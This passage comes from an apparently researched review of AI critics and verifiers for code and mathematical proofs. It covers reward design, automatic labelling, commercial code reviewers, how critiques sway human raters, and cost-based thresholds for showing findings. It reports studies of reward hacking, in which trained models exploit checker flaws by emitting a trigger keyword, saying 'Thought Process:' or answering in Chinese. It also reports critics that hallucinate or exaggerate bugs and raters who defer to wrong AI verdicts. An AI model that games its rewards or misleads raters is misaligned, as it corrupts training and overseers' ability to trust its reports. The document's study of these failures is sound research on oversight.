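R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_Z rewards the model for predicting that score and describing the proof's issues accurately. If the proof is worthless, the model receives 0 for calling it correct and 0.24 for reporting the failure and explaining it correctly. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the reward still favors writing good proofs much more strongly than reporting bad ones.

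### Other ways to reward explanations

Two months before DeepSeekMath-V2, Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare each solution with a correct one and write a critique. They selected critiques for training only by whether their final verdicts were right. Access to a correct solution should make invented errors less likely, but the filter can't detect the ones that remain. The verdict-based reward in their later reinforcement learning also failed when most of the training solutions were wrong, because the critic learned to call every solution wrong. Its recall and clean-item flag rate would then both be 100%. The researchers avoided the problem by balancing the data.

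A newer approach scores critics with a fixed rule instead of a model that judges their explanations. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained critics to decide whether an image matches its description. When a critic finds a mismatch, it must draw a box around the faulty region. The reward is the area where this box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A critic can't raise that score with a persuasive explanation, as it might with a judge model.

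One critic's score on an image-verification benchmark rose from 0.650 to 0.661 when it was trained with boxes, and to 0.662 when it was trained instead with written explanations that a judge model graded. Boxes worked about as well as text in this test, and their reward took much less computation. But the benchmark measures the accuracy of verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the explanations became more faithful.

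The researchers also found that multiplying the rewards for verdict and explanation, as DeepSeek did, did little to improve verdicts. Under that rule, a critic learns nothing about explanations from cases where its verdict is wrong. Training on the two tasks separately worked better. This is consistent with DeepSeek's result, since Shao and colleagues reported better explanations with unchanged score accuracy, and they also trained their verifier on meta-verification as a separate task.

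For code, the closest equivalent to a box would be a line number. Checking it would reveal when a critic points to the wrong line, but not when it misdescribes the bug on the right line. For example, a critic could correctly mark the `startswith` line in the /safedir program but wrongly claim that the test rejects every valid path.

### Labelling proofs without people

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for people to find and the proofs took longer to grade. Shao and colleagues therefore combined repeated readings with second checks to produce new training labels automatically:

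1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that give the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets the label 1.
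5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. If three analyses score a proof 0 and the checks confirm two of them, the label is 0. If the checks confirm only one, the evidence is too weak for a label of 0 and the confirmed issue rules out a label of 1, so the proof goes to the experts or is dropped.

Finding a subtle error is hard, so the procedure makes many attempts and doesn't require most of them to succeed. Confirming an error already pointed out is easier, and a majority vote works well for that. If a single assessment accepts 80% of real issues and 30% of invented ones, a majority vote of five independent assessments accepts 94% and 16%.

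The value of k sets the balance between wrong labels and discarded proofs. Suppose, for example, that each of eight analyses has a 30% chance of producing a confirmed issue on a flawed proof and a 5% chance on a correct one. Suppose also that all analyses with confirmed issues give the same score and that no analysis gives a lower one.

| Outcome | Flawed proof, k = 1 | Correct proof, k = 1 | Flawed proof, k = 2 | Correct proof, k = 2 |
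|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed | 94% | 34% | 74% | 6% |
| Labelled correct | 6% | 66% | 6% | 66% |
| Discarded or sent to experts | 0% | 0% | 20% | 28% |

Requiring a second valid analysis cuts the share of correct proofs that are falsely labeled from 34% to 6%, but it leaves a fifth of the flawed proofs and more than a quarter of the correct ones unlabeled. The share of flawed proofs that pass as correct doesn't change with k, the number of valid analyses required, because it depends only on how often all eight analyses fail.

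If detection chances vary between proofs as much as they did between Dong's programs, more flawed proofs will pass as correct than this table suggests. An error that the verifier never detects always produces a label of 1, and retraining on such labels could reinforce the verifier's tendency to miss that kind of error. The procedure fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

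The researchers used a stricter rule when searching for solutions to competition problems. The search stopped early only if a proof passed 64 separate analyses without an objection. If each independent analysis had a 1% chance of a false objection, a correct proof would pass only 53% of the time, and with a 5% chance it would pass 4% of the time. A rule this strict is practical only if the verifier almost never objects to a correct proof, or if it repeatedly objects to the same few correct proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the system scored 118 out of 120 when experts graded its best proofs. To compare models on easier problems, the researchers instead used a majority vote of eight analyses.

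### Reviewing one's own review

Asking a model to improve its own review takes less compute. The two versions of CR-Bench call this step reflection. The instructions make finding missed bugs the first priority, ahead of filtering, and tell the model to remove only obvious false positives and to keep an issue when in doubt.

The first version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) found that reflection raised detection but lowered the usefulness rate. CR-Bench-v2 (Pereira and colleagues) found that it raised both. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which both versions used.

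| Version and model | Detection: before → after | Usefulness: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, GPT-5.2 | 27.0% → 32.8% | 83.6% → 66.1% |
| March 2026, GPT-5-mini | 18.4% → 27.6% | 74.3% → 47.7% |
| CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 | 26.4% → 32.2% | 81.7% → 89.5% |
| CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5-mini | 21.3% → 28.2% | 74.8% → 78.5% |

In the March version, reflection raised the number of useless comments per pull request from about 1.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.2, and from 1.3 to 4.5 with GPT-5-mini. These estimates assume that each known bug received at most one hit, in which case recall divided by precision gives the number of comments per pull request.

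One known difference between the versions is that CR-Bench-v2 discourages the judge from labelling a comment as noise. This can't easily explain the whole reversal, because usefulness before reflection was almost the same in both versions. With the same judge and a stricter prompt that counts unsupported speculation as noise, reflection still raised GPT-5.2's usefulness from 38.2% to 50.7%. The reviews may have changed, but the published figures don't show what caused the reversal.

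Detection rises more consistently. In CR-Bench-v2, it rises for all four models under all three judges, and the increase is statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model before reflection, the increase is not significant under any judge. Pereira and colleagues don't report the cost of the extra model calls, so it is unclear whether reflection is better than spending the same amount on independent readings and a separate check.

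### Second checks in commercial use

Companies have built both methods into the tools their engineers use every day. The figures below are self-reported, and none comes from a controlled comparison with and without the second check.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs. A verification step then removes false positives, and the system ranks the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. At Anthropic, the reviewer reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

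If that last figure were a true error rate, the check would have to reject almost every false finding. If 30% of the agents' findings were real and the check passed 90% of those, it could pass only about 0.4% of the false ones to reach 99% precision. The agents' precision may already be well above 30% before the check, or engineers may ignore some wrong findings without marking them. Anthropic gives no recall figure, so it is unknown how many real bugs the check discards.

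Uber uses a longer series of filters, described in *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025). Specialised assistants first write comments on bugs, security and company coding rules. A second prompt gives each comment a confidence score, and the system drops those below a threshold that depends on the assistant, the programming language and the type of comment. It then merges duplicates and suppresses types of comment that developers have rarely found useful. This last filter can remove nitpicks that a check for accuracy would keep.

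Engineers who rated uReview's comments marked 75% as useful. Uber tested several pairs of models on code with known issues, and the best F1 score came from Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer and OpenAI's o4-mini-high as the grader. The runner-up also combined an Anthropic writer with an OpenAI grader. This fits the idea that models from different companies share fewer mistakes, but the graders also differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing companies.

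Uber's uReview also uses repeated readings to estimate how often developers act on its comments. It reviews the final version of the code five times and counts a comment as addressed if none of the five reviews raises a similar point. By this measure, developers addressed 65% of the comments. Roy Choudhary and colleagues chose five runs because this virtually eliminated missed detections. But if an issue has only a 20% chance of reappearing in each review, all five will miss it 33% of the time, and the system will wrongly count the comment as addressed. Half of Terra's catches in Dong's study were that hard to reproduce, although uReview's comments have already passed a confidence filter and may be more stable.

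## What false alarms and nitpicks cost a labelling pipeline

Some false findings and nitpicks get past every filter and reach the person who rates the answer. If the rater believes a false finding, they give the answer a wrong label. Even if they don't, refuting it leaves them less time to look for flaws the critic missed. If the critic makes the same false claim about many answers, raters who believe it repeat the same labelling mistake, and the model trained on their labels learns that mistake as if it were a preference.

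### A worked example

Suppose a critic attaches three spurious findings to each of 1,000 answers, and a rater needs three minutes to review each finding. Reviewing all 3,000 takes 150 hours. If raters accept 5% of the findings, 150 false claims enter the data.

These figures are invented, and small changes to them matter a lot. Tencent's developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each static-analysis warning, and at that pace the same findings would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Hurrying raters saves time but may lead them to accept more false claims. At one minute per finding the work takes 50 hours, but if raters then accept 10% of the findings, they accept 300 false claims.

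If raters accept 5% of false findings and judge each one independently, about 14% of answers with three false findings (1 − 0.95³) end up with at least one accepted. Some of those answers would have received the same rating anyway, for instance because they also had a real bug. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's hallucinations, but doesn't say how often.

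The effect of lost attention is harder to measure. A rater who has 20 minutes for an answer and spends nine of them on spurious findings has 11 left to read the code. The rater misses a real bug as a result only if they would have found it in those nine minutes.

### Why a true complaint can spoil a label

A rater can't refute a nitpick, because it is true, so they have to decide how much it matters. The contractors in the CriticGPT study agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught a known bug.

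Nitpicks can also change which answer raters prefer. In RLHF, raters compare two answers, and a minor fault counts against an answer only if somebody mentions it. On the /safedir task, a rater who reads that the function opens files only for reading may prefer another answer that also opens them for writing, though the user never asked for that. Longer answers may be marked down most, since they contain more to nitpick.

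The logistic formula for preferences gives a rough estimate of how much a nitpick can affect labels. Suppose raters would choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. A nitpick that lowers the better answer's score by 0.4 would reduce that rate to about 61%. In 1,000 such comparisons, raters would choose the worse answer about 90 more times, even though none of them believed anything false.

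### What contractors did with pre-filled critiques

CriticGPT's developers tested contractors working with the critic by pre-filling their review forms with its output. The contractors could run the code and consult reference manuals. They often kept the critic's comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often edited the wording or added their own.

The contractors in effect served as a second check on the critic's findings. McAleese and colleagues found that the teams of contractors and critic wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people alone, and about as comprehensive as the critic's own. The teams hallucinated bugs and nitpicked less often than the critic, but more often than people alone. They achieved a better trade-off between comprehensiveness and these false alarms and nitpicks than the critic could reach by search alone.

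The contractors' deletions therefore removed some but not all of the false claims, without an obvious loss of coverage. People working without the critic invented fewer problems than the teams did, so some of the false claims that remained in the teams' critiques probably came from the critic. Contractors rarely added comments, perhaps because the critic had left little to find, or because they stopped looking once they had a list to edit. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

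The teams' better trade-off did not lead to a higher overall preference for their critiques. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons, with a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. They preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone to those of unassisted people in 62.8% of comparisons, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Adding a contractor reduced false claims, which matters if the critiques feed a labelling pipeline, but there is no sign that raters liked the resulting critiques better than CriticGPT's own.

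### Rechecking "flawless" answers

Such teams produce critiques, but a labelling pipeline needs ratings. McAleese and colleagues tested a use closer to the pipeline's by running the trained critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these were not coding tasks, so they fell outside the critic's training. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the reviewer indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers similarly low only 6% of the time.

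The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Part of the difference comes from selection, because a useful critic flags answers that are more likely to be flawed. The critiques may also have helped reviewers notice flaws they would have overlooked, or persuaded them to downgrade answers that had no serious flaw. For example, if 20% of the flagged answers had a serious flaw that reviewers always recognised, and reviewers wrongly downgraded 5% of the rest, they would downgrade 24% in total, and one in six of those downgrades would be a mistake. Giving other raters the same flagged answers without the critiques would isolate the effect of selection.

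The critic still looks like a good use of reviewers' time. With it, reviewers made one substantial downgrade for about every four reviews, compared with one for about every 17 in a second reading without it. But roughly three in four flagged reviews took up reviewers' time without substantially lowering the rating. Some of those flags were presumably false, and others were true but minor.

### False alarms when raters choose between two answers

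In the contest-problem experiment described earlier, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between a passing and a failing solution. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, with or without critiques.

False alarms do particular damage in this kind of task. One solution in each pair is correct, so a critic that claims a serious bug in both gives the rater no reason to prefer either. Imagine a rater who relies entirely on the critic, picks the solution it did not object to, and tosses a coin if it objected to both or to neither. If objections to the two solutions are independent, the rater's accuracy is

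accuracy = ½ + (recall − clean-item flag rate) ÷ 2

Only the difference between the two rates matters. The table applies the formula to operating points reported earlier. The upper and lower pairs come from different sets of programs, so comparisons make sense only within a pair.

| Critic and instructions | Recall | Correct code flagged | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 86% |
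| GPT-4o, explanation and fix | 100% | 73.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 57% |
| Terra, told to look beyond the visible tests | 60.9% | 36.7% | 62% |

The longer prompt helped GPT-4o catch the last few bugs but ruined the comparison. Terra's false alarms more than doubled with the extra instruction, which still helped because recall rose by more. Real raters also read the code and can dismiss an objection, so their accuracy depends less on the critic than the formula assumes. The size of this difference depends on how readily they believe the critic.

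### How readily raters believe an assistant

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Later experiments give some idea of when this happens, but most tested crowdworkers on factual questions rather than professional programmers on code.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences from Gemini's answers with the help of an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. It was right on only about 60% of these, while unassisted raters averaged 69.3%. Separate groups, averaging about 72 participants each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

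Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were the most accurate, at 73.3%. The evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and they did no worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right but lowered it significantly below the unassisted level where the verdict was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Raters followed the wrong verdicts even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

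A critic's finding resembles the harmful version because it combines a verdict with an argument for it. The result suggests giving raters evidence they can check, such as the quoted line and an input that makes the program fail, and leaving the verdict to them. However, the experiment did not involve code review. In a later round, evidence alone also stopped helping on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters significantly worse. By then the pool of raters had gained practice, and unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

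More time for checking doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants read a model's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They got 74% right, about the same as if they had accepted every model answer (75%). After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The half who also received the model's suggestions for what to look up did no better, at 73%.

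In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people discussed questions with a model that was also right on 75% of them. Their final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the model's own. When the model was wrong, they still moved towards its answer, on average about half as far in log-odds as when it was right. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers deferred less and were more accurate when the model was wrong, but this comparison was exploratory and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

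Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something similar with GPT-5-mini, showing people its two most likely answers when it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Showing alternatives seems to have prevented harm, but people benefited mostly by adopting correct answers and seldom by catching errors.

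People can sometimes improve on a critic, though many errors can remain after they have checked its work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who assessed a small model's critiques of university-entrance mathematics answers were right 56.25% of the time, 8.59 percentage points more often than the critiques. Judging critiques can also take less time than doing the task from scratch. On an English examination with a larger model, people took 15.5 minutes when they judged critiques, compared with 22.4 minutes when they answered the questions themselves.

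### One critic behind many raters

Pipelines often collect several ratings of the same answer so that individual mistakes cancel out. That works less well if every rater has read the same critique.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how GPT-4's suggestions affected the labels that 410 annotators gave to themes in conversations about health and local politics. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The suggestions did not save time. In the health conversations, annotators took 54 seconds per passage without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the increase may come from an extra question about the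 suggestions' quality.

Majority voting could not remove the shift, because the annotators had moved in the same direction. The unassisted majority found one theme, that people based their vaccination decisions on data, in four of 200 passages, while the assisted majority found it in 19. Agreement among annotators also rose, which would have counted as an improvement in a pipeline that uses agreement as a sign of quality. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.79 against the assisted labels and 0.47 against the unassisted ones, although its output was the same.

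These themes were open to interpretation, so the suggestions were not necessarily wrong. Experts might also have resisted them more. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial that hints at a similar effect. Four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With a single paper, the narrower range could be chance, but anchoring by the critique would also explain it.

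In the worked example, the harm from the 150 accepted claims depends on how alike they are. If they concern 150 unrelated details, they mostly add noise to the reward model's training data. If many of them repeat the claim that `os.path.abspath` leaves the two dots in a path, the reward model can learn to give lower scores to programs that use that function. The model trained on those scores may then add pointless checks or choose a worse method.

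### What wrong verdicts do to training

McAleese and colleagues did not measure how biased labels affect the trained model. The closest evidence comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or model checks each answer and its verdict becomes the reward, with no human rating. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong in *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

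Accepting a bad answer corresponds to a critic's miss, and rejecting a good one to a false alarm. If the errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

When a critic's objections determine the reward, J equals the critic's recall minus the rate at which it flags clean items. The same difference determined the imaginary rater's accuracy. Theory predicts that learning slows as J falls towards zero, stops at zero and reverses below it.

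Training can work despite a lot of random error in the rewards. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

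Errors that the trained model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues gave a checker for arithmetic problems a flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing a particular keyword. The trained model learned to produce the keyword and solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model ignored a similar flaw that worked only half the time, because it was not worth exploiting. In another case, a language-model judge tended to approve openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

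On this evidence, a critic's misses are more dangerous than its false alarms when its verdicts are used directly as rewards, because a model gains nothing from triggering a false objection. In code-generation experiments with J held at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for training with no errors. False rejections also hurt training. When researchers corrected those made by a rule-based checker, the trained model's final score rose from 51.82 to 54.46. Models also learn to work around false rejections. One began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

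When raters compare two answers, false alarms are more dangerous than these results suggest. A false objection to one answer favors the other, even if the other is worse. If a critic always objects to `os.path.abspath` and raters believe it, avoiding that function becomes a way to win the comparison, and a model can learn to do that as easily as it can learn a keyword.

A critic that shares the trained model's misconceptions could cause a different kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi report experiments in which the answer key included the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A correction designed for random errors did not help, even when it was given the true error rates. Pipelines without human raters, such as DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling, are the most exposed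 to these errors because nobody with different beliefs checks the labels.

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. In RLHF with critics, human raters can also reject a critic's claims before they become rewards, and a reward model trained on the raters' labels may average out some random mistakes. The distinction between random and learnable errors should still apply, but the effects may differ in size.

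### The missing experiment

No study described here measures how a critic's operating point affects the quality of the model trained with its help. Measuring this would require running separate data-collection loops at several operating points and comparing the resulting models, an experiment that McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

A useful version would also need a loop without a critic and the same number of rater hours in every loop. A critic that wasted raters' time would then yield fewer labels, so the comparison would capture both the time spent refuting false findings and the harm done by believing them. It would have to score the final models with hidden tests or raters who had seen no critiques. Otherwise, a bias introduced by the critic could count as an improvement, as it did when Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels it had influenced.

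A smaller and cheaper experiment could randomly give raters critiques from one of two operating points, or no critiques, and check their choices against hidden tests. This would extend the contest-problem experiment to several settings. It would measure wrong labels and time spent, but not which wrong labels a model would learn.

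## Choosing an operating point

A team that can move a critic along its frontier still has to decide where to stop. OpenAI decides finding by finding, comparing what a comment is likely to save the developer with what it is likely to cost. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to show the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the loss a developer avoids by learning about a real problem. C_verification is the effort the developer spends checking a claim, whether or not it is true. C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong claim, such as an unnecessary change to the code.

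### The break-even probability

A finding is worth showing if the expression is above zero. Writing p for P(correct) and 1 − p for P(incorrect), the condition is

p × C_saved − C_verification − (1 − p) × C_false alarm > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (C_verification + C_false alarm) ÷ (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose a real bug would take up 120 minutes later if nobody noticed it now, checking a claim takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Showing a warning then saves time on average if its probability of being right is above 30 ÷ 140, or about 21%. A developer should therefore see warnings that have a 25% chance of being right, even though most of them are false.

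If the problem would waste only 5 minutes, the formula gives 30 ÷ 25, or 120%, which is impossible for a probability. Even a claim that is certainly true takes 10 minutes to check and saves 5. This is the case against nitpicks, such as Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. But a developer can confirm a typo in seconds rather than 10 minutes, so the formula counts more heavily against minor claims that take some work to verify.

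Verification time is hard to estimate in advance. In a talk, Trębacz described thinking that a reviewer's comment was wrong, then finding after an hour of digging that it was right. If checking takes 60 minutes instead of 10, the break-even probability in the example rises from 21% to 57%. If the critic supplies an input that makes the program fail and checking takes 2 minutes, the break-even probability falls to 16%, so a finding that was too doubtful to show can become worth showing.

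C_saved should include only what the critic itself saves. Catching a bug that the test suite would find an hour later saves less than catching one that would reach customers, and a second comment about the same bug saves nothing.

### Why severity changes the threshold

With the same costs for checking and false alarms, the break-even probability varies widely with the harm a bug would do:

| Cost avoided if the finding is real | Break-even probability |
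|---|---|
| 5 minutes | never worth showing |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 60% |
| 2 hours | 21% |
| 20 hours | 2.5% |

Any single confidence threshold will be wrong for some of these findings. A critic with a 40% cut-off would show a 30-minute problem assigned 45% confidence, at an expected loss of 7.5 minutes. It would hide a 20-hour problem assigned 30% confidence, although showing it would save more than five and a half hours on average. Separate minimums for confidence and severity have the same fault, because even very high severity can't then make up for low confidence.

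A low threshold for severe findings makes the critic's severity estimates more important. CriticGPT, for example, exaggerated a nitpick when it described the read-only limit in the /safedir program as a possible source of vulnerabilities. If the filter uses such an exaggerated estimate, it will show the nitpick as a security bug.

### Comparing two configurations

The rule for single findings needs probabilities that match how often the findings are true. A team without them can still compare two configurations of a critic on the same test items. Each additional flawed item caught gains C_saved − C_verification, and each additional clean item flagged loses C_verification + C_false alarm. The looser configuration is better if

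rise in recall ÷ rise in clean-item flag rate > (clean items ÷ flawed items) × (C_verification + C_false alarm) ÷ (C_saved − C_verification)

With the costs used above, the last fraction is 30 ÷ 110, or 0.27. Dong's instruction to look beyond the visible tests raised recall by 30.9 points and flags on correct code by 20.7, a ratio of 1.5. The instruction is worth using if one program in five is defective, which requires a ratio of 1.1, but not if one in twenty is, which requires 5.2. The break-even point is about 15% defective, so a team should make its critic more cautious about flagging as the code it reviews improves. The calculation assumes one finding per flag and that each flag on a defective program identifies the real fault.

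### What F-scores assume about costs

Benchmarks often rank critics by F1, which combines precision and recall without mentioning costs. F1 is one member of a family of scores:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Counting findings makes the built-in weights easier to see:

F_β = (1 + β²) × hits ÷ ((1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false findings)

The Fβ score weights a missed bug β² times as heavily as a false finding. A miss therefore counts the same as a false finding in F1, four times as much in F2, and a quarter as much in F0.5. In the two-hour example, a miss means losing a saving of 110 minutes and a false finding wastes 30 minutes. The ratio is 3.7, so F2 would be the closest match.

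Choosing a suitable β doesn't make the score equivalent to the cost rule. If each real finding matches a different bug, F1 equals

2 × hits ÷ (findings reported + bugs present)

Adding a finding with probability p of being real raises F1, on average, whenever p is greater than half the current F1. The best tool in SWR-Bench had an F1 of 19.4%, so it could improve its score by adding findings with as little as a 10% chance of being real. A critic with an F1 of 90% would need findings with more than a 45% chance, even if a false finding wasted as much of the developer's time and a missed bug did as much damage in both cases.

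Results in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) illustrate how the ranking depends on β. Its review agent had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20% across configurations. Claude Code, running on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max, had a higher recall of 23–29% but a precision of only 7–8%. At the midpoints of these ranges, OpenCodeReview leads by 21% to 12% on F1, but the two are almost level on F2, at 18% and 17%.

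Under the two-hour assumptions, a hundred findings would save about 23 hours net at 31.5% precision and waste about 32 hours at 7.5%. But the precision figures come from matching comments to a list of known issues, and some unmatched comments may describe real issues.

F1 also changes with the share of items that are flawed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, for an F1 of 67%. If one patch in six were wrong, a share that Shen, Zhang and Wang consider realistic for Django, the same error rates would give an F1 of 58%.

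### Critics for developers and critics for training

For reviews that developers read, OpenAI accepts modestly lower recall to reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, however good it is at finding bugs. For example, a hypothetical critic that catches 60% of bugs, but whose comments developers read only half the time, has an effective recall of 30%. One that catches 45%, and whose comments they read 90% of the time, has an effective recall of about 40%. Trębacz and colleagues don't measure how quickly false alarms erode trust, but C_false alarm should still include the later findings that developers ignore because of earlier false alarms.

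OpenAI has the opposite preference for the automated checks it uses when training models to write code. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates over-sensitive reward models. False alarms don't take up anyone's time because nobody has to read each verdict. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted.

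The research on wrong rewards that Gupta and Joshi reviewed supports part of this position, because a model has fewer wrong acceptances to exploit when the critic catches more mistakes.

*RLAC* (2025) reports a possible case from code generation. A reward model was trained on about 300,000 preference pairs from data with noisy and incomplete tests, and it lowered a coding model's HumanEval score from 91.5 to 89.0. The paper attributes the drop to reward hacking, but the drop amounts to about four of the benchmark's 164 problems, and the paper was arguing for a competing method.

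Over-sensitivity still harms training, because random errors weaken the signal as J falls, where J is the critic's recall minus the rate at which it flags clean items. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming tasks with artificial errors and reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0, below which training makes the model worse.

Making a critic stricter can sharply lower J. When GPT-4o had to add an explanation and a fix, it caught the last few buggy HumanEval programs, but J fell from 0.71 to 0.27 because it rejected many more correct ones. That would be worthwhile only if the trained model could exploit those last few misses. When errors are random, extra sensitivity helps only if recall rises by more than the flag rate does.

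If false rejections follow a pattern, a model trained on them can also learn bad habits. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that over-optimises for its training checks may start to write overly cautious or stylised code. They give this as a reason to train the deployed reviewer separately, but it is also a reason not to make the training checks too sensitive.

OpenAI's tolerance for false alarms also isn't suitable for critiques that human raters read, because false claims waste the raters' time and can distort their labels.

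### High recall first, then a filter

A pipeline can search with a critic that reports almost everything and then filter the findings with a second check, so no single critic needs both high recall and high precision. This order makes sense because a filter can remove a false finding but can't restore a bug that the critic didn't report.

The cost formula shows when a check is worth using despite the real bugs it removes. Suppose a critic produces 100 findings, of which 30 are real, with the two-hour costs. Showing all of them saves 3,600 minutes and uses 2,400, for a net gain of 1,200. A check that passes 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones leaves 27 real and 14 false. The net gain rises to 2,550 minutes, even though the check removes three real bugs.

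A training pipeline can apply the same idea to rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a fast rule-based checker that sends only the answers it rejects to a small language model, which takes more compute but can recover the correct ones. *ExecuCritic* uses a stricter filter, in which the model that writes code learns from the critic only when the critic agrees with the result of running the program.

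The kind of comment a filter removes matters as much as how strict the filter is. OpenCodeReview's filter deletes only comments that the changed lines directly contradict. It keeps findings about how a change affects other files, because the changed lines alone can't refute them. *OpenCodeReview* credits this design for keeping precision above 25% in runs that produced 700 to 1,100 comments.

A team can also train a filter on developers' reactions. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict which of CodeRabbit's comments developers would reject. The best reached an F1 of 76%, compared with 64% for large models that received only a prompt. But developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the study, so predicting rejection every time would have reached an F1 of 72%, if the reported F1 refers to the rejected class and the test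 data had the same mix.

### What acceptance rates measure

Once a critic is in use, its owner can count how often people act on its comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. By October 2025, the system was handling over 100,000 external pull requests a day.

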